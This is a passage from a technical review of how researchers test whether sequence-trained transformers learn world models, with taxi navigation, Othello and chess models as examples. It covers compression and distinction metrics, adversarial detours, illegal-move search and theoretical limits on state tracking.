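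The shortest-route models may have scored lower than the random-walk model partly because the test prefixes were less like their training data. The prefixes all come from random walks, and a set of shortest routes doesn't determine what a model should predict after a taxi has wandered. Vafa and colleagues write that the prefixes also had to meet the threshold, which should have removed the strangest ones, but the rest need not have looked like shortest routes. The results still show that the shortest-route models can't replace the map, because the map gives the right answer after any legal prefix.

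Other researchers have obtained similar scores. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained their own model on the shortest routes and measured a compression precision of 0.11, a distinction precision of 0.36 and a distinction recall of 0.21. They also trained models to predict up to eight tokens ahead, with extra loss terms that tie these predictions to the network's later activations. The model with the highest compression precision, 0.14, had a distinction precision of only 0.29. It treated more histories alike than the first model did, but was slightly worse at telling different ones apart.

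*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) compared four training objectives on the random walks, using six passes through the data instead of one. Every model's top prediction was legal 100 per cent of the time, but their compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. The ordinary next-token model scored 0.65. The highest-scoring model also learned to predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next token.

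These compression scores depend on implementation details. Beckmann and colleagues ran Vafa and colleagues' original code on the released networks. The three original models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.52, close to the published values. But the two networks from Teoh and colleagues scored 0.52 and 0.56, below their published scores of 0.65 and 0.71. When scored with the same code, the ordinary next-token model did no better than the original random-walk model, despite training for longer. A difference of 0.1 between scores in different papers is therefore not good evidence that one model has learned more than another.

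### What a failed compression test measures

Vafa and colleagues take a failed pair to mean that the model did not recognise that two routes led to the same state, but the test is strict. A sampled continuation can run to 80 tokens, and with 30 continuations a pair passes only if all 2,400 tokens clear the threshold. If a model failed independently on one token in 3,500, about half of all pairs would fail. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with treating the two prefixes alike at nearly every step. Some failures may also be very small. A pair scores 0 even if the only failure is a token with a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other.

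Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the problem begins where the two routes meet. For each of 60 intersections, they fixed two 12-turn routes leading to it and changed only the destination.

| Distance to the destination, in turns | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
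| 46–60 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

The routes into the intersection were the same in every row. The experimenters could read the correct intersection from the network's activations after both routes in 99.8 per cent of cases. They conclude that the failures come mainly from the difficulty of the whole ride, including the continuation, and not from a mismatch where the routes meet. In a related run, about 28 per cent of the sampled continuations contained an illegal move. For the random-walk model, a low compression score therefore largely reflects errors on long rides of a kind that was rare in training.

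The model still fails, since an accurate map would score 1 at every distance, but this changes the explanation of its score. A tester who wants to know whether a model merges two histories should report the score for each length of continuation, because a single average mixes errors about the current state with errors made dozens of tokens later. The experiment used only the random-walk model. The shortest-route models may fail for other reasons, since the probe read their current intersection less reliably. Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-route model did worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

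### Drawing the map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each model's routes imply. They sampled a route from the model for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections in place, starts with no streets, and follows each route turn by turn. When the map has no street leaving the current intersection in the stated direction, the algorithm adds the real one. If no real street runs that way, it adds a false street to an intersection within half a mile, choosing the intersection from which it can follow the rest of the route furthest.

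The algorithm allows only one street in each direction from an intersection, and at most four streets in total. Some sets of routes can't fit on any such map. For example, if two routes go east from the same intersection and then stop at different destinations, one street can't serve both. The algorithm leaves out routes it can't fit. For the random-walk model, it left out 1,987 of the 6,400 routes, or 1,491 when the experimenters allowed eight streets per intersection.

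On the resulting map, some streets leave an intersection heading north-west but end somewhere to the east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets between their ends. The noise control described in the previous section gave a map much closer to the real one. In that control, the experimenters gave a random wrong label to a single turn in each of 20 per cent of the routes, to match the share of the model's own routes that were invalid.

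The control rules out isolated errors as the explanation, but those are the easiest errors for this algorithm to repair. If one turn in a correct route has the wrong label, the algorithm can usually add a false street between two neighbouring intersections, and the rest of the route still fits. If a model loses track of its position, its later turns fit some other part of the city, and the algorithm has to add a long street to get there. A model with an accurate map could therefore produce a tangled drawing if it sometimes lost its place. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this is true of the random-walk model, because they found an accurate map inside the same network. A later section examines their evidence.

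Drawing the map can also magnify errors. Only about 1,280 of the random-walk model's routes were invalid, but the algorithm failed to fit about 700 more than that, so hundreds of valid routes no longer matched the map once it contained false streets. The same effect can occur in the noise control, so comparing the two maps is still useful, but the model's map alone is weaker evidence. The method also has some value for comparing models. Teoh and colleagues drew maps for their four models, and the one with the highest compression score had the fewest false streets, most of them short.

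### The Othello models

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two of the Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on synthetic games of random legal moves.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

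The championship model failed nearly every compression test. When two orders of play led to the same board, it allowed some continuation after one order but rejected the same continuation after the other. The synthetic model came close to a perfect score on all three measures, so a transformer trained only to predict the next token can pass these tests.

The comparison favours the synthetic model because it trained on about 180 times as many games and because the test boards came from random games, which resemble its training data but not the championship model's. A fairer test of the championship model would use pairs of tournament openings that reach the same board through different orders of moves, as often happens in play. Without such a test, the score of 0.00 is good evidence that the model has not learned rules that hold for any legal game, but weaker evidence about how it treats expert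 games.

The compression and distinction tests require only a model's outputs, so a tester can also use them to compare networks with different internal designs. If a model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask the model directly whether a continuation is allowed. Vafa and colleagues did this with large language models, using seating puzzles that a later section covers.

### Choosing the acceptance threshold

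All these scores depend on the acceptance threshold. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with other thresholds. They used smaller samples, which is why the scores at 0.01 differ slightly from those in the main table.

| Threshold | Random walks: compression | Random walks: distinction recall | Shortest routes: compression | Shortest routes: distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
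| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

As the threshold falls, the model allows more tokens after every prefix. Fewer continuations count as disagreements, so compression improves. Eventually the model allows almost everything, like the corridor model that never separates two positions, and distinction recall drops sharply. At a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model passes 99 per cent of compression tests but finds only 11 per cent of the true distinguishing suffixes. A tester who reported only compression could give it a nearly perfect score by choosing a low threshold.

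Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. The table supports this for the model trained on the true shortest routes, which recovers less than a third of the distinguishing suffixes at every threshold. The size of the random-walk model's failure is much less certain. At a threshold of 0.0001, its distinction precision is 1.00 and its recall 0.97, and it passes 79 per cent of the compression tests, compared with about half at 0.01. Nothing about the street map makes 0.01 the right choice. A lower threshold would include legal turns that are very improbable, for example because they lead away from the destination when the taxi has few turns left. But a network also gives small probabilities to illegal turns, and a low threshold would count some of those as legal.

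Instead of using a fixed threshold, a tester can count the $k$ most probable tokens as legal. This works poorly for a street map because the number of legal turns varies between intersections. With $k = 2$, even a model with the true probabilities would make mistakes wherever one or three turns are legal. The random-walk model's distinction recall was 0.30 for $k = 1$, 0.73 for $k = 2$ and 0.51 for $k = 4$, so the score depends on the rule for accepting tokens as well as on the model.

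Another option is to allow the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold $p$, so the number of allowed tokens varies with the model's predictions. The random-walk model's compression precision was only 0.16 with $p = 0.9$, but rose to 0.54 with $p = 0.99$ and 0.73 with $p = 0.999$. Its distinction scores were perfect at the two higher values. It did better than the other models under most of these rules, but no setting gave it a perfect score on all three measures.

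## Forcing the model off the paths it was trained on

The usual next-token test averages over sequences that resemble the training data, so mistakes the model makes only in rare situations hardly lower the score.

Suppose a model of the five-position corridor always makes a legal prediction, except that it predicts R whenever the last ten tokens were all S. That prediction is illegal only at position 5. On a long random walk, the walker is at position 5 about 15 per cent of the time, and the last ten tokens were all S in only one in 1,024 of those moments. The model's top prediction is therefore legal about 99.985 per cent of the time. A tester who chooses the tokens can expose the mistake every time by feeding the model four Rs followed by ten Ss. The test is fair because all these tokens are legal, so a model that had learned the rules would pass.

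### Detours in the taxi task

Vafa and colleagues gave each taxi model an origin and a destination from the test set and generated a route by always taking the model's most probable turn. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced that turn with a detour. A random detour is a legal turn chosen at random, and an adversarial detour is the legal turn to which the model gives the lowest probability. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination within the 100-turn limit after each detour, so a driver with the true map would always succeed. The table gives the share of rides that were valid.

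| Training routes | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes, random street lengths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest routes | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes, random street lengths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
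| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A rough calculation suggests that a single detour is usually enough to make the model trained on shortest routes fail. Its training routes average about 38 turns. If the test rides are similar, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would leave 68 per cent of rides without one, close to the 69 per cent that succeeded. If one detour is usually enough, that would also explain why adversarial detours were hardly worse for this model than random ones.

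The random-walk model handles detours far better, partly because its training routes consist of random legal turns, so a ride with a few detours still looks like its training data. When three turns in four are detours, the model has to steer the taxi to its destination with the few turns it controls. Some of its failures at that rate may therefore come from poor planning rather than a wrong map. A later section examines what happens inside the network on such rides.

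Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. The model trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly regardless of the detours, while the model trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Searching for illegal moves in chess

A detour takes the model somewhere unfamiliar, but not necessarily somewhere it makes mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity built opponents that choose legal chess moves in order to provoke illegal replies. Write $W(s)$ for the set of legal moves after a sequence $s$, and $d(s)$ for the move that the model plays. Their definition of a sound model is that

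$$d(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

A single illegal reply shows that a model is unsound, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is sound. The definition needs no acceptance threshold and applies even to rule systems that no finite automaton can describe.

The opponent plays White and the model plays Black, always choosing its most probable tokens. After a sequence $s$, White plays the legal move $a$ with the highest score. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's move. In the table, $m(b \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole move $b$, and $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the error of a probe that reads the board from the network's activations.

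| Opponent | Score of White's move $a$ |
|---|---|
| Illegal-move attack | $\max_{b \notin W(sa)} m(b \mid sa)$ |
| Probe attack | $\mathcal{L}_B(sa)$ |
| Adversarial detours | $-m(a \mid s)$ |
| Model's own choice | $m(a \mid s)$ |
| Random play | none: any legal move is equally likely |

For every move White could make, the illegal-move attack finds the model's most probable illegal reply. It then plays the move for which that reply is most probable. This takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as an opponent that needs only one prediction per move. The least adversarial of the five opponents lets the model choose White's moves as well, correcting any that are illegal.

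Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. All had the GPT-2 architecture and 86 million parameters. Three of the datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish plays White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No training game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

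The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second, the legal-move objective, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the squares from which a piece can legally move, and then over the squares that piece can reach, rather than to predict the player's move. It teaches the rules directly, without any preference for good moves. The other two objectives each add a linear board probe to one of the first two and train the probe and the network together.

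On 10,000 unseen games, the twelve models trained on the largest datasets (10 million random games, Stockfish and Lichess) made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. The opponents then played each model 1,000 times, starting from ten-move openings in that model's training data. An attack succeeded if the model made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. None of the 24 models was sound. These are the success rates against two models trained on 10 million random games.

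| Opponent | Next-token objective | Legal-move objective |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move attack | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random play | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Probe attack | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial detours | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Model's own choice | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The next-token model makes about one illegal move in 700 on ordinary test games. The illegal-move attack defeated it in 97 per cent of games, which lasted only about 52 moves on average after the opening. Adversarial detours succeeded less often than random play, so a model that passes a detour test may still have many flaws that a more direct search would find.

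The types of error suggest what the models failed to learn. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square clearly has the wrong board state. More often, the models chose a piece that could not legally move, or made errors such as jumping over another piece or castling illegally. These errors can come from either an incorrect board state or an incorrect rule. The illegal-move attack provoked them more often than the other opponents did.

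### Familiar and unfamiliar openings

The Lichess model trained on next tokens seemed much harder to defeat. The illegal-move attack succeeded in only about 38 per cent of games that began from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model's moves were leading play towards positions like those in its training data, so they replaced the openings with random legal moves.

| Opponent | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
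|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move attack | about 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random play | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial detours | about 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Model's own choice | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Probe attack | about 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

After 60 random moves, the illegal-move attack succeeded in 86 per cent of games. The random openings are also longer than the familiar ones, so part of the increase may come from starting later in the game. Testing 60-move openings from human games would separate the two effects. The result still shows that the model is unsound, since all of these positions are legal.

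Some of the failures from familiar openings are weak evidence of whether the model has learned how pieces move. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns. It is therefore reasonable for a model trained on them to predict an early end, but the test counts this as a violation. When White followed the model's own choices, wrong endings accounted for 0.21 of the 0.29 success rate and illegal moves for only 0.03. For most other combinations of model and opponent, illegal moves were the main cause of failure.

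### Does it help to train on every legal move?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the legal-move objective has a positive effect, but their table of success rates suggests the opposite. On the three random datasets, they compared it with the next-token objective, without the joint probe, against all five opponents. In 14 of these 15 comparisons, the opponent defeated the legal-move model more often than the next-token model. In the other, the rates differed by about one percentage point. On Lichess, random play succeeded in 11 per cent of games against the next-token model and 91 per cent against the legal-move model.

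Other measurements support the authors' conclusion. On ordinary Lichess test games, the legal-move objective reduced the share of illegal moves from 0.15 to 0.02 per cent. Against random play, games with the legal-move model lasted 132 moves on average instead of 50.

The length of the games may explain the conflict. A model trained on human games imitates players who are trying to win, so it can checkmate a random opponent before it reaches a position it handles badly. A model trained to give all legal moves equal probability does not favour moves that lead to checkmate, so its games run on towards 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Many models, especially those trained with this objective on large datasets, suddenly become very unreliable beyond that point. Longer games therefore make a model look worse by success rate and better by average length. A fairer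 comparison would stop every game before move 150 and report illegal moves per position.

Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse after move 150 as evidence that the models don't use a representation of the board that is independent of game length. However, GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game. A network could therefore fail there even if it had tracked the board well until then.

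The collapse doesn't account for all the failures. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more models with the LLaMA architecture, which handles token positions differently. Some of these could make legal moves beyond move 150, but they were less sound overall, and most of their errors came earlier in the game. The illegal-move attack succeeded against the Lichess next-token version in 66 per cent of games from familiar openings.

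### A readable board that the predictions ignore

The probe attack tests whether the model's moves depend on the board that a probe reads from its last layer. If they do, positions that confuse the probe should also lead to illegal moves. The attack made the probe much less accurate, but against the Lichess next-token model it succeeded less often than random play. Even when it succeeded, only 19 per cent of the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so errors in that board can't explain the rest.

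Training the probe and the network together gave a similar result. On Lichess, it raised the accuracy of the probe, which reads the board from the network's last layer, from 97 per cent of squares to almost 100 per cent. But the share of legal moves on test games stayed at about 99.8 per cent, and the illegal-move attack still succeeded in about 35 per cent of games.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the probe's error and the prediction error at the last layer, which are the directions in which a small change to the activations would most increase each error. If the two tasks relied on the same features, these directions should tend to align. Averaged over 10,000 games, the cosine of the angle between them was between 0 and 0.034 for every model, so they were nearly perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probe and the move predictor use independent parts of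 the representation.

This is good evidence about the last layer, but an earlier layer could use the board to work out the legal moves and pass on only the result. The gradient of the next-token loss also depends on which legal move the player chose, which the board alone doesn't determine. Finding out whether earlier layers use the board requires editing their activations, as a later section explains.

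### Training the network to predict its own next state

Some researchers have tried to make models more robust by changing what they predict during training. A transformer can look back at any earlier token at every step, so nothing forces it to keep an up-to-date summary of the past. Teoh and colleagues add that pressure with next-latent prediction. Let $h_t$ be the network's final-layer activations after $t$ tokens. They train a small second network $g$ to predict the next activations from the current ones and the next token $x_{t+1}$:

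$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The training loss has three parts: the usual next-token loss, the distance between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and the true $h_{t+1}$, and the difference between the token probabilities that the two produce. In the taxi task, $g$ is also applied repeatedly to predict up to eight steps ahead. Because $g$ has no access to earlier turns, $h_t$ has to contain whatever $g$ needs to keep track of the taxi. After training, the transformer generates routes without $g$.

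Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token probabilities and the predicted activations are both exact, $h_t$ contains everything about the past that affects the probabilities of future tokens. They call such a summary a belief state. From $h_t$ one can compute the probabilities of the next token, then use $g$ to find $h_{t+1}$ for each possible token, and so on to the end of the sequence.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same state produce the same activations, because a network that stored the entire route in $h_t$ could also satisfy both conditions. The evidence for compression is experimental. The next-latent model's activations vary along about 53 effective dimensions, compared with 160 for the ordinary next-token model.

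On random-walk data, with random detours at 75 per cent of turns, the four objectives that Teoh and colleagues compared gave these results.

| Training objective | Valid rides with detours | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 85% | 0.65 |
| Several future tokens, predicted separately | 95% | 0.64 |
| Several future tokens, predicted jointly | 87% | 0.32 |
| Next token and next latent state | 95% | 0.71 |

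Predicting several tokens separately helped with detours as much as next-latent prediction did, but it barely changed the compression score. The joint objective halved the compression score but did slightly better on detours than ordinary training. Detour and compression scores therefore don't always move together, although they appear to in the original taxi results.

### Preventing shortcuts in multi-token prediction

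Zhong and colleagues found that training a network to predict several tokens ahead can also teach it false transitions. They trained a small linear model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When trained to predict only the next step, the model learned only the transitions in the data. When it was also trained to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the transition from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so the training signal for reaching E from A strengthened A's links to both.

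The same problem appeared in transformers trained on routes through random graphs with 100 nodes. Predicting four tokens ahead instead of one raised the average probability of an illegal shortcut from 0.000027 to 0.000104 and lowered the total probability of legal moves from 0.995 to 0.985.

Their remedy, latent semantic enhancement, adds two terms to the loss. Let $\hat{h}_{n,k}$ be the activations from which the network predicts the token $k$ steps after position $n$. One term pulls them towards the activations that the network actually has just before that token:

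$$\sum_{k=2}^{K} \left\lVert \hat{h}_{n,k} - h_{n+k-1} \right\rVert^2.$$

The network computes $h_{n+k-1}$ after reading all the true intermediate tokens, so this target reflects a legal route. The other term pulls $\hat{h}_{n,k}$ towards the network's stored vector for the correct token. With both terms, the probability of an illegal shortcut in the four-token model fell to 0.000063, still higher than with ordinary next-token training.

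In the taxi task, Zhong and colleagues trained models on shortest routes and replaced 1 per cent of turns with random detours. The share of valid rides was 0.692 for next-token training, 0.716 for eight-token prediction and 0.733 for eight-token prediction with latent semantic enhancement, each with an uncertainty of about 0.015. The total gain of 0.041 is about twice its uncertainty, but the part due to latent semantic enhancement is too small to distinguish from chance.

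The detour scores in these studies come from very different set-ups.

| Experiment | Training routes | Passes through the data | Detour rate | Next-token model | Best new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original taxi study | random walks | 1 | 75% | 0.74 | – |
| Next-latent study | random walks | 6 | 75% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Original taxi study | shortest routes | 1 | 1% | 0.69 | – |
| Latent semantic enhancement study | shortest routes | 30 | 1% | 0.69 | 0.73 |

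The score of 0.95 for next-latent prediction should be compared with the 0.85 that Teoh and colleagues' own next-token model scored, not with the earlier 0.74. Teoh and colleagues used a narrower network than the original study, with 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and trained it for longer. They also tested only pairs whose shortest route has at most 50 turns, where the original study allowed up to 100, so that failures would be less likely to come from poor planning. The 0.95 doesn't show that next-latent prediction works better than latent semantic enhancement, because the studies of the two methods used different training routes and detour rates.

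Neither study used adversarial detours or searched for sequences that cause illegal turns, so the new objectives may have made failures rarer without removing the situations that lead to them. In the original study, the choice of training routes made a much larger difference than either objective did, though the random-walk model was also larger and was trained on far more data.

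## Testing longer sequences and what the architecture can compute

A DFA's transition table works at any length, because the next state depends only on the current state and the next token. A pattern that fits corridor walks of up to 50 tokens may stop working at the 51st. Researchers therefore test models for length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on sequences longer than those in training. The Reber network passed such a test on strings more than three times as long as any it had trained on. Many of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models became unreliable soon after a game passed the length of their longest training games.

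A model can fail for three reasons. The architecture may be unable to compute the state at every length, whatever its weights. Suitable weights may exist, but training may not reach them. Or training may produce a method that gives the right state only at the training lengths. The score alone isn't enough to tell which reason applies. If a model is perfect up to 50 tokens and fails at 60, its method works only on short sequences, but the same architecture might or might not do better with different weights.

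### Counting instead of stepping

A network can find the position in the corridor without following the walk step by step, because after any legal sequence the position is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls.

A transformer layer combines information from earlier tokens through attention, which computes weighted averages. Suppose the layer gives every token the same weight and assigns R the value 1, L the value −1 and S the value 0. After $T$ tokens the average is

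$$\frac{\#R - \#L}{T} = \frac{\text{position} - 1}{T}.$$

Neighbouring positions therefore differ by only $1/T$, and the same average means different things at different lengths.

| Position | Average after 50 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

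An average of 0.02 means position 2 after 50 tokens, position 3 after 100 and position 5 after 200. If a network trained on walks of up to 100 tokens has learned the right conversion only for those lengths, it may treat 0.02 as position 3 after 200 tokens and allow an R into the wall. It could avoid this by also averaging over a marker at the start of the sequence, which gives it $1/T$ for comparison. But the averages for neighboring positions still get closer together as the walk gets longer, so the network needs more numerical precision to distinguish them.

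Counting gives the position only if the walk has been legal. To check legality, the network must also confirm that the running count never left the range from 0 to 4. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program that does almost the same check for brackets nested up to four deep. The program is written in C-RASP, a small programming language based on comparing counts, which theorists use to describe what transformers can compute. It compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets at every point, then checks that no earlier point broke the limits. It becomes a program for the corridor if we replace the brackets with R and L, ignore S, and drop the requirement that the brackets balance at the end.

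Simple counting fails if a move into a wall is legal but leaves the walker in place. From position 1, the sequence L L R then ends at position 2, but the formula gives 0. The network has to find the last moment when the walker was at a wall and count from there. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer of depth two can do this for any number of positions and any chosen sequence length, although the network's width grows with the sequence length.

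### Combining transitions in a tree

The wall example is a special case of a question that Liu and colleagues asked about every finite automaton. An automaton takes $T$ steps to read $T$ tokens, so how can a transformer produce the right state with a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than $T$?

The solution is to combine transitions before applying them to a state. Each token defines a function that maps each possible state to the next one. Combining the functions of two neighbouring tokens gives a function for the pair, combining the functions of two neighbouring pairs gives a function for four tokens, and so on. Here is how this works in the original corridor, where moves into a wall are illegal.

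| Tokens | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | reject |
| L | reject | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| R L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | reject |
| L R | reject | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| R L L R | reject | 2 | 3 | 4 | reject |

The last row comes from applying the third row and then the fourth. The combined functions keep information about the walls that a plain count loses. For example, R L and L R both have a count of zero, but R L is illegal from position 5 and L R is illegal from position 1.

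Each round of combining doubles the number of tokens covered, so eight tokens need three rounds and 1,000 tokens need ten. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton with state set $Q$ in this way on sequences of length $T$, with depth proportional to $\log T$ and no component wider than about $|Q|^2$. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$. A shortcut in this sense still gives the correct state for every sequence of length $T$.

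For many automata the depth need not grow with $T$. Parity takes a single layer, in which attention counts the 1s and the rest of the layer checks whether the count is odd. More generally, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a large class of automata, called solvable, can be built by chaining together counters that wrap round like a clock and memory units that store the latest value written to them. One transformer layer can simulate either part, and the number of parts in a chain depends on the number of states but not on $T$. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the bound on the width grows doubly exponentially with the number of states and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the parts.

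In experiments, shallow transformers learned shortcuts for a wide variety of automata through ordinary training. But the shortcuts worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of sequence and at unseen lengths, and when Liu and colleagues limited the supervision, the transformers did worse than recurrent networks. These results are consistent with the theorems, which provide a separate network for each length $T$. A parity network for 50 tokens only has to classify the counts from 0 to 50 as odd or even, so there is no reason to expect it to give the right answer for a count of 51.

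### Why five objects are harder than three

In permutation tracking, each token rearranges a row of objects, and the order of the tokens matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB. The constant-depth constructions work for three objects, because the automaton is solvable, but not for five, because the 120 possible orders form an automaton that isn't solvable.

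The argument that fixed-depth transformers cannot track five objects comes from circuit theory, which studies networks of simple logical gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, if a gate may count how many of its inputs are 1. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has only two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

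1. A TC⁰ circuit can reproduce the computation of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that its width grows at most polynomially with $T$ and its numerical precision at most logarithmically.
2. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a problem about permutations of five objects.
3. If such a transformer could track five objects at every length, TC⁰ circuits could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal.

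Most theorists believe the classes are different, but nobody has proved it in about 40 years of trying, so the limit on transformers is conditional. The limit also concerns only what happens as $T$ grows without bound. The tree method needs just ten rounds of combining for 1,000 permutations, so the argument doesn't rule out a transformer with a few dozen layers handling that many, and it wouldn't explain a failure on 20.

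In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined which method trained transformers use. They trained or fine-tuned language models to give the order of the objects after each permutation, and compared the models with four possible algorithms: one that follows the permutations step by step, one that computes the result in constant depth, the tree method, and a variant of the tree method that starts with parity. Each algorithm should leave a different pattern in the network. For example, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, restored the original activations at one layer for the tokens up to a chosen position, and checked whether the original answer came back. If a model uses the tree method, the number of tokens they need to restore roughly doubles with each layer.

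Models of various sizes and architectures learned one of the two tree methods. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of the constant-depth algorithm. The parity variant relies on every permutation being either even or odd, depending on how many swaps produce it. Adding up the parities rules out half of the 120 orders, and the tree then selects among the other 60. The models struggled to learn this second stage reliably, and which of the two methods they learned sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. The method varied between training runs, but the researchers could push a model towards one by first training it on a related task.

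These models use a method that is correct but works only up to a limited sequence length. In the tree method as Li, Guo and Andreas describe it, a token's activations at layer $l$ represent the combined effect of the last $2^l$ permutations. A six-layer network can therefore cover at most 64 permutations, unless it combines more than two groups in one layer.

### Which rules transformers extend to longer strings

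Transformers often fail to extend parity to longer strings, which the circuit argument gives no reason to expect. Earlier researchers had proved that, with an idealised method of training, transformers can generalise to longer strings on every language that C-RASP can describe. They had also found experimentally that transformers tend to fail on other languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) establishes exactly which regular languages C-RASP can describe and gives a procedure for deciding whether the language of any given DFA is among them. Parity is not, although a one-layer transformer can compute it at any single length.

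Their leading example is a pair of very similar languages. A string in $(ab+bbaa)^*$ consists of any number of blocks, each either $ab$ or $bbaa$, while in $(ab+aabb)^*$ the blocks are $ab$ and $aabb$. C-RASP can describe the first language but not the second, and transformers trained on strings of up to 50 tokens generalized to longer strings only for the first.

Counting explains the difference. The height is the number of $a$s minus the number of $b$s so far. In $(ab+aabb)^*$, the sequences $aabba$ and $abaab$ both have height 1.

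| Sequence | Height after each token | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $aabba$ | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 | $a$ or $b$ |
| $abaab$ | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 | $b$ only |

Both sequences contain three $a$s and two $b$s, and both reach height 0 once, height 1 three times and height 2 once. But they lead to different states, because the suffix $abb$ is legal only after the first sequence. To distinguish them, a network has to determine whether the height was 0 or 2 more recently.

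The other language has a similar ambiguity at height −1, which occurs after the first $b$ and after the first $a$ of a $bbaa$ block. Each complete block visits height −1 twice and height −2 once, so the number of visits to −1 minus twice the number of visits to −2 is 1 after the first $b$ and 0 after the first $a$. A network that counts these visits can tell the two states apart, however many blocks came before.

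The two versions of the corridor differ in the same way. The bracket program shows that the corridor is within C-RASP when moves into a wall are illegal, but it isn't when such moves leave the walker in place. In a corridor with only two positions, the walker would then be wherever the last token other than S sent it, so the network would have to find the most recent L or R. Yang, Veseli and colleagues list this language among those that C-RASP cannot describe. A five-position corridor contains the same problem, because four Ls in a row always lead to position 1 and four Rs to position 5. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize to longer walks only in the version where moves into a wall are illegal, even though the two versions' rules differ only at the walls.

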